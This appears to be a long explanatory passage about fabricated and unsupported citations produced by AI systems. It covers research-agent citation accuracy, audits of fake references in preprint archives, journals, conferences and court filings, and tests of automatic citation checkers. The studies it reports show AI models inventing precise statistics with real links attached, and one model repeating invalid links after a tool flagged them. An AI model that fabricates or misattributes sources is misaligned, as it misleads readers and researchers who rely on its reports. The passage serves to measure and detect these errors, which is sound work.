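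In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that the citations of four AI search engines fully supported only 51.5% of their sentences. The leading models in Onweller and colleagues' later test scored between 39% and 77%. The later test used harder tasks and different rules, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of progress, but there is no sign that unsupported citations have nearly disappeared, as dead links have in some systems.

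### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues found that agents got their facts right less often when they were allowed more tool calls, which are the searches and other actions an agent can take while preparing a report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
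| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6 between the smallest and largest limits, an average of 42. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic at every limit. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up which one said what.

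The first score in each column is unreliable because an agent with two tool calls can't collect many sources. GPT-5.4's first score, 78.6%, is what 11 supported citations out of 14 would give. If it is based on so few citations, the steep drop between 2 and 10 calls could be partly due to chance. Opus 4.6's steadier decline is less likely to be.

Overload is only one possible cause. An agent that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, and a sentence with an exact figure and date is easier to get wrong than a general one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more sources from the effect of a longer, more specific report. Either way, a report with 100 sources isn't necessarily more accurate than one with ten. Several narrow questions may give more reliable citations than one request for everything about seepage, though Onweller and colleagues didn't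 test that.

### Where the errors enter

A deep research agent often consists of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher finds pages and summarises them, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Any of these steps can change a fact or the citation attached to it.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced these changes in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026, these were the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard. For 20 of the benchmark's questions, the researchers compared what each agent wrote with what it had received.

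They distinguish four mistakes. Suppose the orchestrator receives notes that give the north wall's height as four metres, citing source 3, and describe the south wall as lower, with no citation.

- *Hallucination:* the orchestrator writes that the north wall is five metres high.
- *Reliance on uncited input:* it repeats that the south wall is lower, although the notes give no source for this.
- *Uncited output:* it gives the north wall's height correctly but drops the citation.
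- *Insufficient citations:* it combines facts from sources 3 and 5 in one sentence and cites only source 3.

The table shows how often each agent made one of these mistakes, as a share of the sentences that needed a citation.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | none | 61.6% | none |
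| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summarising one page at a time was the safest task. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit do this, while AI-Q's searcher summarises all the results of a search together. When AI-Q's searcher instead copied passages from single pages, only 3.8% of the passages had a problem, usually missing context.

The quality of the model mattered too. AI-Q uses a leading model for its orchestrator, which writes the final text, and a small one for its researcher, which takes the notes. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every step, and its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. The three systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the model.

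In the finished reports, citations fully supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. This share is called citation recall. Citation precision, which is closer to what DeepResearch Bench reports, is the share of citations that support their sentence. If 100 sentences need a source, 70 have one citation each and 60 of those citations fully support their sentence, precision is 86% and recall is 60%. A system can therefore have mostly sound citations and still leave much of its report unsupported. In a later run on 50 questions, AI-Q had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%.

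Low recall doesn't always mean false content. In MS-Agent, only about 11% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations. Most of the rest were citation mistakes, and some reports cited the system's own internal notes, which a reader can't open. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q and 95% in TrajectoryKit. A reader has to spend time finding the source when a citation is missing, but may be misled by a fabricated statistic with a real link next to it if they don't check.

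Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. But their method also tends to attribute errors to the last agent, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake. If the researcher makes up a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, they attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

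Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. The first gave the orchestrator passages copied from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The second added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with each change, and precision rose to 94.1% with the copied passages and 91.0% with the instruction. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be due to chance. Users can put the same instruction in their own requests, but Hirsch and colleagues tested it only inside AI-Q, where the orchestrator's input showed which notes had sources.

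## Fabricated references in published papers and official documents

Rates of fabricated references are much lower in audits of published papers than in experiments that test a model's output directly, because authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove the mistakes before publication. Suppose authors get a fifth of their references from a model, the model fabricates 10% of those, and the authors catch nine in ten of the fabrications. Only 0.2% of the references they publish will be fabricated (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1).

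Auditors also can't see where a reference came from. People garbled references long before chatbots existed, so auditors have to infer that a model was involved, usually from the timing.

### A count across four archives

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four sources, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers took a random tenth of its recent papers. They checked the references in four steps:

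1. A program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic work, and found a match for 95.1%.
2. GPT-4o mini removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references. This reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if it had a matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

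Some of the unmatched references left at the end were real works that no index covers, and others had titles that the software had misread, so Zhao and colleagues didn't try to classify individual references. The unmatched share had been stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they took that level as the normal rate of harmless failures and counted only the excess. If 1% of an archive's references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to models, without knowing which references those were.

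| Archive | Main subjects | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and its figure appears to be scaled up from the one-in-ten sample. The SSRN figure looks too low for its fabrication rate. If 767 fabricated references are 1.91% of the total, SSRN received only about 40,000 references that month, roughly a tenth of its average. Its August records may have been incomplete.

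Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and their method does lower it by counting as valid both real titles with invented authors and invented titles that several papers have already copied. But the subtraction assumes that ordinary failures would have stayed at their 2022 level. If authors now cite more works that the indexes don't cover, some of the excess is harmless. Fabricated references were also more common in the fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, so the evidence for a link with AI goes beyond timing.

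### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that the invented sources were spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore have a largely genuine bibliography with one or a few bad entries, which are harder to notice than a bibliography that is mostly invented.

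Papers with unmatched references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on similar papers without unmatched references. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. By 2025, the two groups were publishing about the same amount. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of unmatched references, perhaps because fewer co-authors read the bibliography.

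Fabricated references tend to credit researchers who are already widely cited. In the arXiv papers, names in fabricated references were 22% less likely than names in real ones to match any researcher's profile, so some of the names were probably invented too. The names that did match belonged to researchers with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. These researchers were also somewhat more likely to be men.

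The same bias appeared in the real references of papers that also contained fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models favour famous authors even when recommending real papers, which would affect far more references than fabrication does. But the comparison doesn't seem to control for the citing authors' experience, and newcomers may cite famous names because those are the ones they know.

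### What moderation and peer review catch

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of the rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references in them had reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv still got through.

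Peer review removed few of the rest. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it excludes any that reviewers rejected because of their references. Rates of fabricated references were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no steady trend in between.

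A fabricated reference in a published paper can get its own entry in Google Scholar, which lists works that other papers cite even when it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist. An engineer who finds the title of a suspicious paper on seepage in Google Scholar has therefore not confirmed that the paper exists. The entry confirms this only if it leads to the paper itself or to the journal's own page for it.

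### Two audits of the same archive

Topaz, who led the test of 26 models on biomedical references, also led an audit of PubMed Central that *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), the researchers scanned 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them.

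| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Both audits found a steep rise, but their rates differ by a factor of about 20. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the end of 2025. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so this is about 0.013% of references, or one in 7,600. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27%, or one in 370, for the same archive in August 2025.

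Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team could examine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods. For each reference with a DOI or PubMed number, the *Lancet* audit used a program to fetch the official record and compare it with the details in the citing paper. If they disagreed, the program searched for the title in four databases and classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

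This method can catch an invented paper only if the reference includes an identifier, which typically belongs to some other paper. Many references to invented papers probably have none, because publishers often add identifiers by looking up each reference in a database, and an invented paper won't be there. The audit covered 97.1 million of the archive's 125.6 million references, and the 23% it left out are the most likely to include fabrications. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they didn't need identifiers.

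The excluded references could account for the whole gap if about 1.1% of them were fabricated, which would raise the *Lancet* rate to 0.27%. That is plausible, but neither team reports a separate rate for references without identifiers.

The two teams also required different levels of proof. The *Lancet* audit had to establish each fabrication individually and filtered out doubtful cases, which probably removed some real fabrications. Its precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The *Lancet* count is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical excess that could include some genuine but obscure works.

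Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that the letter reporting the audit gives too little detail about how the AI system worked and how the team corrected its errors. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the audit treats a fabricated reference mentioned in passing as being as serious as one that a paper's conclusions depend on.

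Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. One of the worst, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, had 18 among the 30 references that the team checked, each on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. Also among the worst were 11 papers in one surgical journal, all with the same two core co-authors, that cited invented work on gene editing, nanovaccines and gut microbes. The researchers see this as a sign of a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers, which matters because doctors and guideline writers use reviews to avoid reading every study themselves.

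### Why the rise came in mid-2024

In both audits, the sharp increase began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team attributes the delay partly to publishing, since a paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That lag is too short to explain an 18-month delay, and it can't explain why the increase began at the same time in preprints, which appear within days.

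Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was the arrival of AI search and research assistants that add citations automatically. Models with search invent fewer references than models without it, but a tool with a lower error rate can still produce more errors if many more people use it to write their bibliographies. Neither team has evidence of which tools the authors used. Topaz's team also lists paper mills and changes in the archive's selection of journals as possible causes.

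### Conference papers checked by hand

Researchers can look up every suspicious reference by hand instead of relying on a statistical excess, but this is practical only for smaller collections. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, did this for 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language technology. Software flagged 2,950 papers, nearly all with only one or two suspicious references, and the researchers checked them by hand. Most were false alarms, but 295 papers had at least one reference that either cited a nonexistent work or got at least two key details wrong.

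Only 20 of these papers were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers), and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software covered only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv. The researchers also stopped checking a paper at its first bad reference, so the total number of bad references is unknown.

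Xu and colleagues did a similar audit alongside their test of 13 models. They extracted 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that software had flagged. They confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with seriously wrong details. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, had 308 of the affected papers.

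This audit is especially useful because it goes back to 2020, before ChatGPT. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference, and in 2025 the share rose by 81% to 1.61%. At the old rate, about 130 papers would have had an invalid reference in 2025, compared with the roughly 235 that did. An untraceable reference in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that its authors used AI.

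Some of the older errors have identifiable human or technical causes. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a well-known paper on image recognition, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced that title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review. Several papers also cite a paper on detecting tampered computer chips that appears only as a Google Scholar entry. The researchers suspect it may be an internal document that the public can't obtain.

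The pattern points more clearly to AI in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education. It reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all in the newest part of the collection. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference gave a real paper's title and venue but credited it to prominent researchers in the field who had written nothing together that year. Zhao and colleagues' method would have accepted this reference because the title exists.

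Conferences have started to look for such references. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 hallucinated references in accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025 and more than 50 in papers submitted to another AI conference, ICLR 2026. Reviewers missed the fabricated references in the accepted papers despite their expertise in language models.

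### Court filings and official reports

Court filings are checked more closely than most bibliographies because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every case. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's 2023 ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The court imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements about what they had done.

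The main record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The quarterly count has fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. The fall may turn out smaller if he later adds more decisions from recent months, and fewer obvious fakes doesn't necessarily mean fewer misdescriptions of real cases.

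The database doesn't show how often legal filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many people used AI without getting caught. Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered. Most entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 such entries and 587 involving lawyers among the 1,492 from the United States in October.

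Some listed cases don't establish that anyone used AI. Charlotin normally lists a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but includes some where AI use was only alleged. In Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) also combines suspected and confirmed cases. National Magazine (2026) reports that Canadian courts flagged fictitious cases in 138 decisions between January 2024 and April 2026, but found or presumed that AI was responsible in only 102.

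In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that they didn't exist and couldn't explain them, but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court didn't decide where they had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that another database, from Axis Intelligence, had nevertheless listed the appeal as an AI incident. The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, so its role should be classified as "unknown".

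Official reports have also contained fabricated references. Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends had at least 14. Zhao and colleagues also mention press coverage of fake citations in a US government report on children's health. They suspect that such errors are more common in government reports, company documents and journalism than in science, because those fields have no comparable index to check against. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody seems to have audited policy or consultancy reports on a similar scale. The engineer has at least as much reason to check the bibliography of a consultant's flood study as that of a journal article.

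### What arXiv, journals and courts now require

arXiv has the clearest penalty. Since May 2026, authors have risked a one-year suspension if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover instruction from the chatbot. The chair of its computer science section announced this in a series of posts on X, according to Tay, who runs data services at Singapore Management University's library. Tay says that suspended authors will afterwards need a peer-reviewed venue to accept their work before they can post it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which this applies only in some cases and typically ends after three such papers.

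arXiv normally holds all of a paper's authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It finds offenders with a detection program and through readers' complaints. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. There is also a question of fairness. Sakai and colleagues argue that a non-existent reference shouldn't lead to an automatic penalty, because an author may have copied it in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Such an author has still cited a paper without opening it, but that was a common fault before AI, and arXiv's rule is about unchecked AI output.

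Journals have no common rule for handling fabricated references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are suspicious. PLOS was still considering whether to screen all references, and doesn't treat a fabricated reference as misconduct in itself, because misconduct requires intent. The organisers of ACL 2026 issued a statement on outright rejection of papers with hallucinated references.

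Editors also disagree about what to do about published papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated sources, and correct the others. Springer Nature has retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references, and an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly didn't exist. But when Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

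Courts mostly apply a duty that lawyers already had. Under US federal rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced them, and Nebraska's Supreme Court has said the same about its own lawyers. Some courts have added explicit rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one state's court rule change requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". But the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a special rule on AI and decided against it.

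Judges also expect certain things of lawyers who find a mistake. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said they might have got a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. In an Oregon case that ended in penalties and costs of about $110,000, the lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. Whoever removes a fabricated reference from any document also has to find a real source for the claim or remove the claim too.

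## How well automatic checks work

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims from ten model answers against the cited papers, which took around ten hours. Few readers have that much time, so researchers have written programs that do parts of this checking. Some check whether a link or paper exists, and some search the source for the quoted words. Others compare a claim with its source, or ask the model again to see whether its answer changes. All of them miss some errors and flag some correct material.

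### Testing links

The simplest check is to open the link. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line program that does this. If a site returns a "page not found" error, urlhealth uses the Wayback Machine to tell stale links from invented ones, as the researchers did in their study. It labels a link "unknown" after any other failure, such as a block on automated visits.

The researchers gave urlhealth to three models as a tool. The models answered 435 expert questions and could test and replace their links before they finished.

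| Model | Links that didn't open, without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

(The first column differs from the rates these models had on the full set of questions, partly because urlhealth sorts links by its own rules.)

These are large improvements, but urlhealth couldn't classify 10% of Gemini's links or about 20% of the other two models' links. The trial also didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model can avoid a dead link by citing a less relevant page that works, or by citing nothing.

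The tool also depends on the model to act on its results. In an early trial with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still didn't work. GPT-5 nano called the tool, then gave the same bad addresses again. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 apparently invented links remained.

### Looking up references

To check a reference that has no link, a program has to extract the title, search for it and decide whether any result is a close enough match. Xu and colleagues used a title-matching program called CiteVerifier to test 13 models and audit conference papers. If CiteVerifier finds nothing, a language model rereads the reference in case the program extracted the title wrongly, and the search restarts.

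When the automatic check rejected references written by models, it was right about 98% of the time, but when it rejected references in published papers, it was right only 29% of the time. Of the false alarms in the published papers, 1,301 were works that people could find by hand, and 490 were websites, software and other sources that academic indexes don't list.

The main difference was that about half of the models' references were fabricated, while only about one in 3,000 references in the published papers was bad. When bad references are that rare, even a very low rate of false alarms produces more false flags than correct ones.

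Suppose a collection of flood studies has 2,000 references, of which 100 (5%) are fabricated, and a tool catches 95% of fabricated references but wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The tool would flag 95 fabricated references and 95 of the 1,900 good ones, so half of its flags would be wrong. The table shows how the same tool would do on other collections.

| Share of references fabricated | Flags that are right | Unflagged references that are fabricated |
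|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.27% | 5% | 0.01% |

The last row uses Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedical papers in August 2025. The 5% row is closer to what a user might get from a model. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5.1 drafted legal documents, and 6.6% of its case citations were to cases that didn't exist or had another name.

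A reference that passes this tool is very likely to be real, but a flagged one may be real too and needs a closer look. The engineer could run a second, equally accurate tool on the 190 flagged references. If the two tools' mistakes were unrelated, the second would again flag about 90 of the fabricated references and only 5 of the good ones. In practice, such tools search many of the same indexes, so if one can't find a council report, the other probably won't either.

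Measuring how many bad references a tool misses is harder. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the published references that CiteVerifier had accepted and found no bad ones. But with a sample of that size, up to about 0.75% of accepted references could still be bad. Across 2.2 million references, that would be over 16,000, more than 20 times the 739 bad references they found.

### Why good references get flagged

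The tools anyone can download are much less accurate than the one in the worked example. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with a problem, such as an untraceable work, a wrong title or a DOI that didn't work. *CheckIfExist* (2026) introduced one of the five, a free program that looks up references in several academic databases.

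| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, so its flags did not help separate bad references from good ones in these documents. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and HalRef was designed for papers in one layout. Nearly a third of these references had a problem. If only 5% did, and RefChecker kept the same error rates, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

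Many false alarms occur because the program misreads the document. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects a serious case of this in its own first version, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research led to nothing. Extracting the text from PDFs had often removed the space after an identifier, so the program looked up the identifier with part of the next web address attached, and failed. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and found no references in 16 of the 50 surveys.

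For the new version, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' original files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 were among the 939 citations flagged in the first version. Anyone who audits PDFs can misread references in this way. Zhao and colleagues' method offers some protection because they subtracted the failure rate from before ChatGPT, which would also have included failures caused by misread references.

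Even when a program reads a reference correctly, the database it searches may not contain the work. Naboulsi searched five databases for 40,840 model-written citations and could neither confirm nor rule out 35% of them. Academic indexes don't cover US court decisions, so a case's absence from them doesn't show that it was fabricated. Naboulsi looked for cases in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, and recorded any missing ones as unverifiable, not fabricated.

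A separate label for doubtful cases makes the other labels more reliable. The program in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) scores each reference's best match in two databases, then labels the reference "existing", "unresolved" or "fabricated". People checked a sample of 100 references and found that "existing" was right 97% of the time and "fabricated" 88%. The unresolved group contained real papers with incomplete records and fabrications that partly resembled real papers, so a person has to sort them.

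Commercial tools also need people to check their results. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists then checked the 100 that the company's tool had ranked as most suspicious. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed not to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were real, and the other 13 were unclear. Some of the false alarms arose because the tool didn't always recognise the different ways journals format references.

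### Fabrications that pass a lookup

İlter found 13 fabricated references, nine of which recombined parts of real ones. One cites Self-Refine, a well-known AI paper, with the correct identifier, but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and lists invented authors. A program that checks only whether the identifier leads to a real paper would accept this reference.

Comparing author names exposed only two of the nine. The program has to find the real paper before it can compare the names, and in five cases the altered title kept it from doing so. In the other two, it treated the reference as the same paper under a different title. İlter's first automatic pass had put eight of the 13 fabrications in the mildest category, as partial matches to real titles. The sample is small, and nobody independently checked İlter's verdicts, which an AI assistant helped to prepare. Still, the results suggest that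 a "minor discrepancy" in a tool's report deserves as much attention as "not found".

### Matching quotations

A model's claims are easier to check if it quotes the exact words that support each one. A program can then search the source for those words, which takes no judgement and very little computing.

Quotation matching has to allow for legitimate cuts. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian law, used a model that often joined the opening of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and skipped the text between them. Lawyers quote this way too, but a plain search would reject the result as fabricated. GRACE accepts such a quotation if every fragment appears word for word in the act. This rule can also accept a misleading cut. If an act states that an operator "may not, without consent, close the gates", the rule would accept "may ... close the gates", because both fragments appear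 in the act.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four US medical guidelines. Every model received the same sections of the guidelines and had to follow each claim with a short, exact quotation from those sections. A program searched the sections for each quotation, ignoring small differences in formatting. A judge model then decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations.

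| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Supported after a search for more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models quoted accurately, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy. Its quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. Other claims changed "should" to "must", or applied advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Quotations that contradicted the claim were extremely rare.

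When the judge model searched the rest of the text that Opus 5 had read, it found evidence for 316 more claims, which raised the supported share to 85%. Opus 5's low score therefore doesn't mean that most of its claims were wrong. Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences need more evidence, but it scored lower on sentences of similar length too. Most models improved when the instructions required the quotation to support every point, and users can easily add this requirement to their own requests.

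A genuine quotation can support the whole claim and still mislead. Suppose the engineer's report states that the north wall meets the standard, provided the pumps are working. A model writes that the wall meets the standard and quotes only "the north wall meets the standard". Those words are in the report, and a judge given only the quotation will rate the claim as fully supported. The reader has to check the rest of the sentence to find the missing condition.

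Some systems point to a place on the page instead of quoting it, which would help with charts and tables. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on answering questions about images of pages and marking the text, table or picture that held the evidence. Without training for this task, even the largest models rarely scored above 35% for marking the right place, and the smallest often scored below 10%. Training raised the scores of medium-sized models by more than 20 points. A marked place is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from there, unless the developer has trained the model to mark its evidence.

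### Comparing claims with sources

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires interpreting text, so automatic checkers use a language model. SAFE, an older method that many studies still use, splits an answer into single facts and runs five searches for each. It uses only the extracts shown in search results, so it can accept a false claim when an extract is ambiguous or miss the proof of a true one.

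The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HALLUHARD works in four steps:

1. A model picks out claims that have both a reference and some content to check.
2. It searches for the source, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads web pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides separately whether the reference is right and whether the source supports the content. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web freely.

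This judge was tested against the two postgraduates' ten hours of work. The table shows how often each method agreed with the verdicts both postgraduates settled on, and how often the postgraduates agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Is the reference right? | Does the source support the content? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
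| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three methods handled references about as well as people did, but were less reliable on content. The HALLUHARD judge did best on content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. However, its lead over SAFE is about seven claims out of 120, all from answers to research questions, so it could be partly luck.

An error rate of 12% also matters when a judge measures other models. If the judge wrongly fails 12% of good claims and wrongly passes 12% of bad ones, a model with a true failure rate of 24% will appear to have a rate of about 30%. Nobody has shown that this judge's errors are so evenly balanced, but a percentage from a judge model can easily be several points off, even if it looks exact.

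Legal citations are even harder to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from court briefs written before 2022 and added some false, model-written case summaries. They then gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and had it look for the errors.

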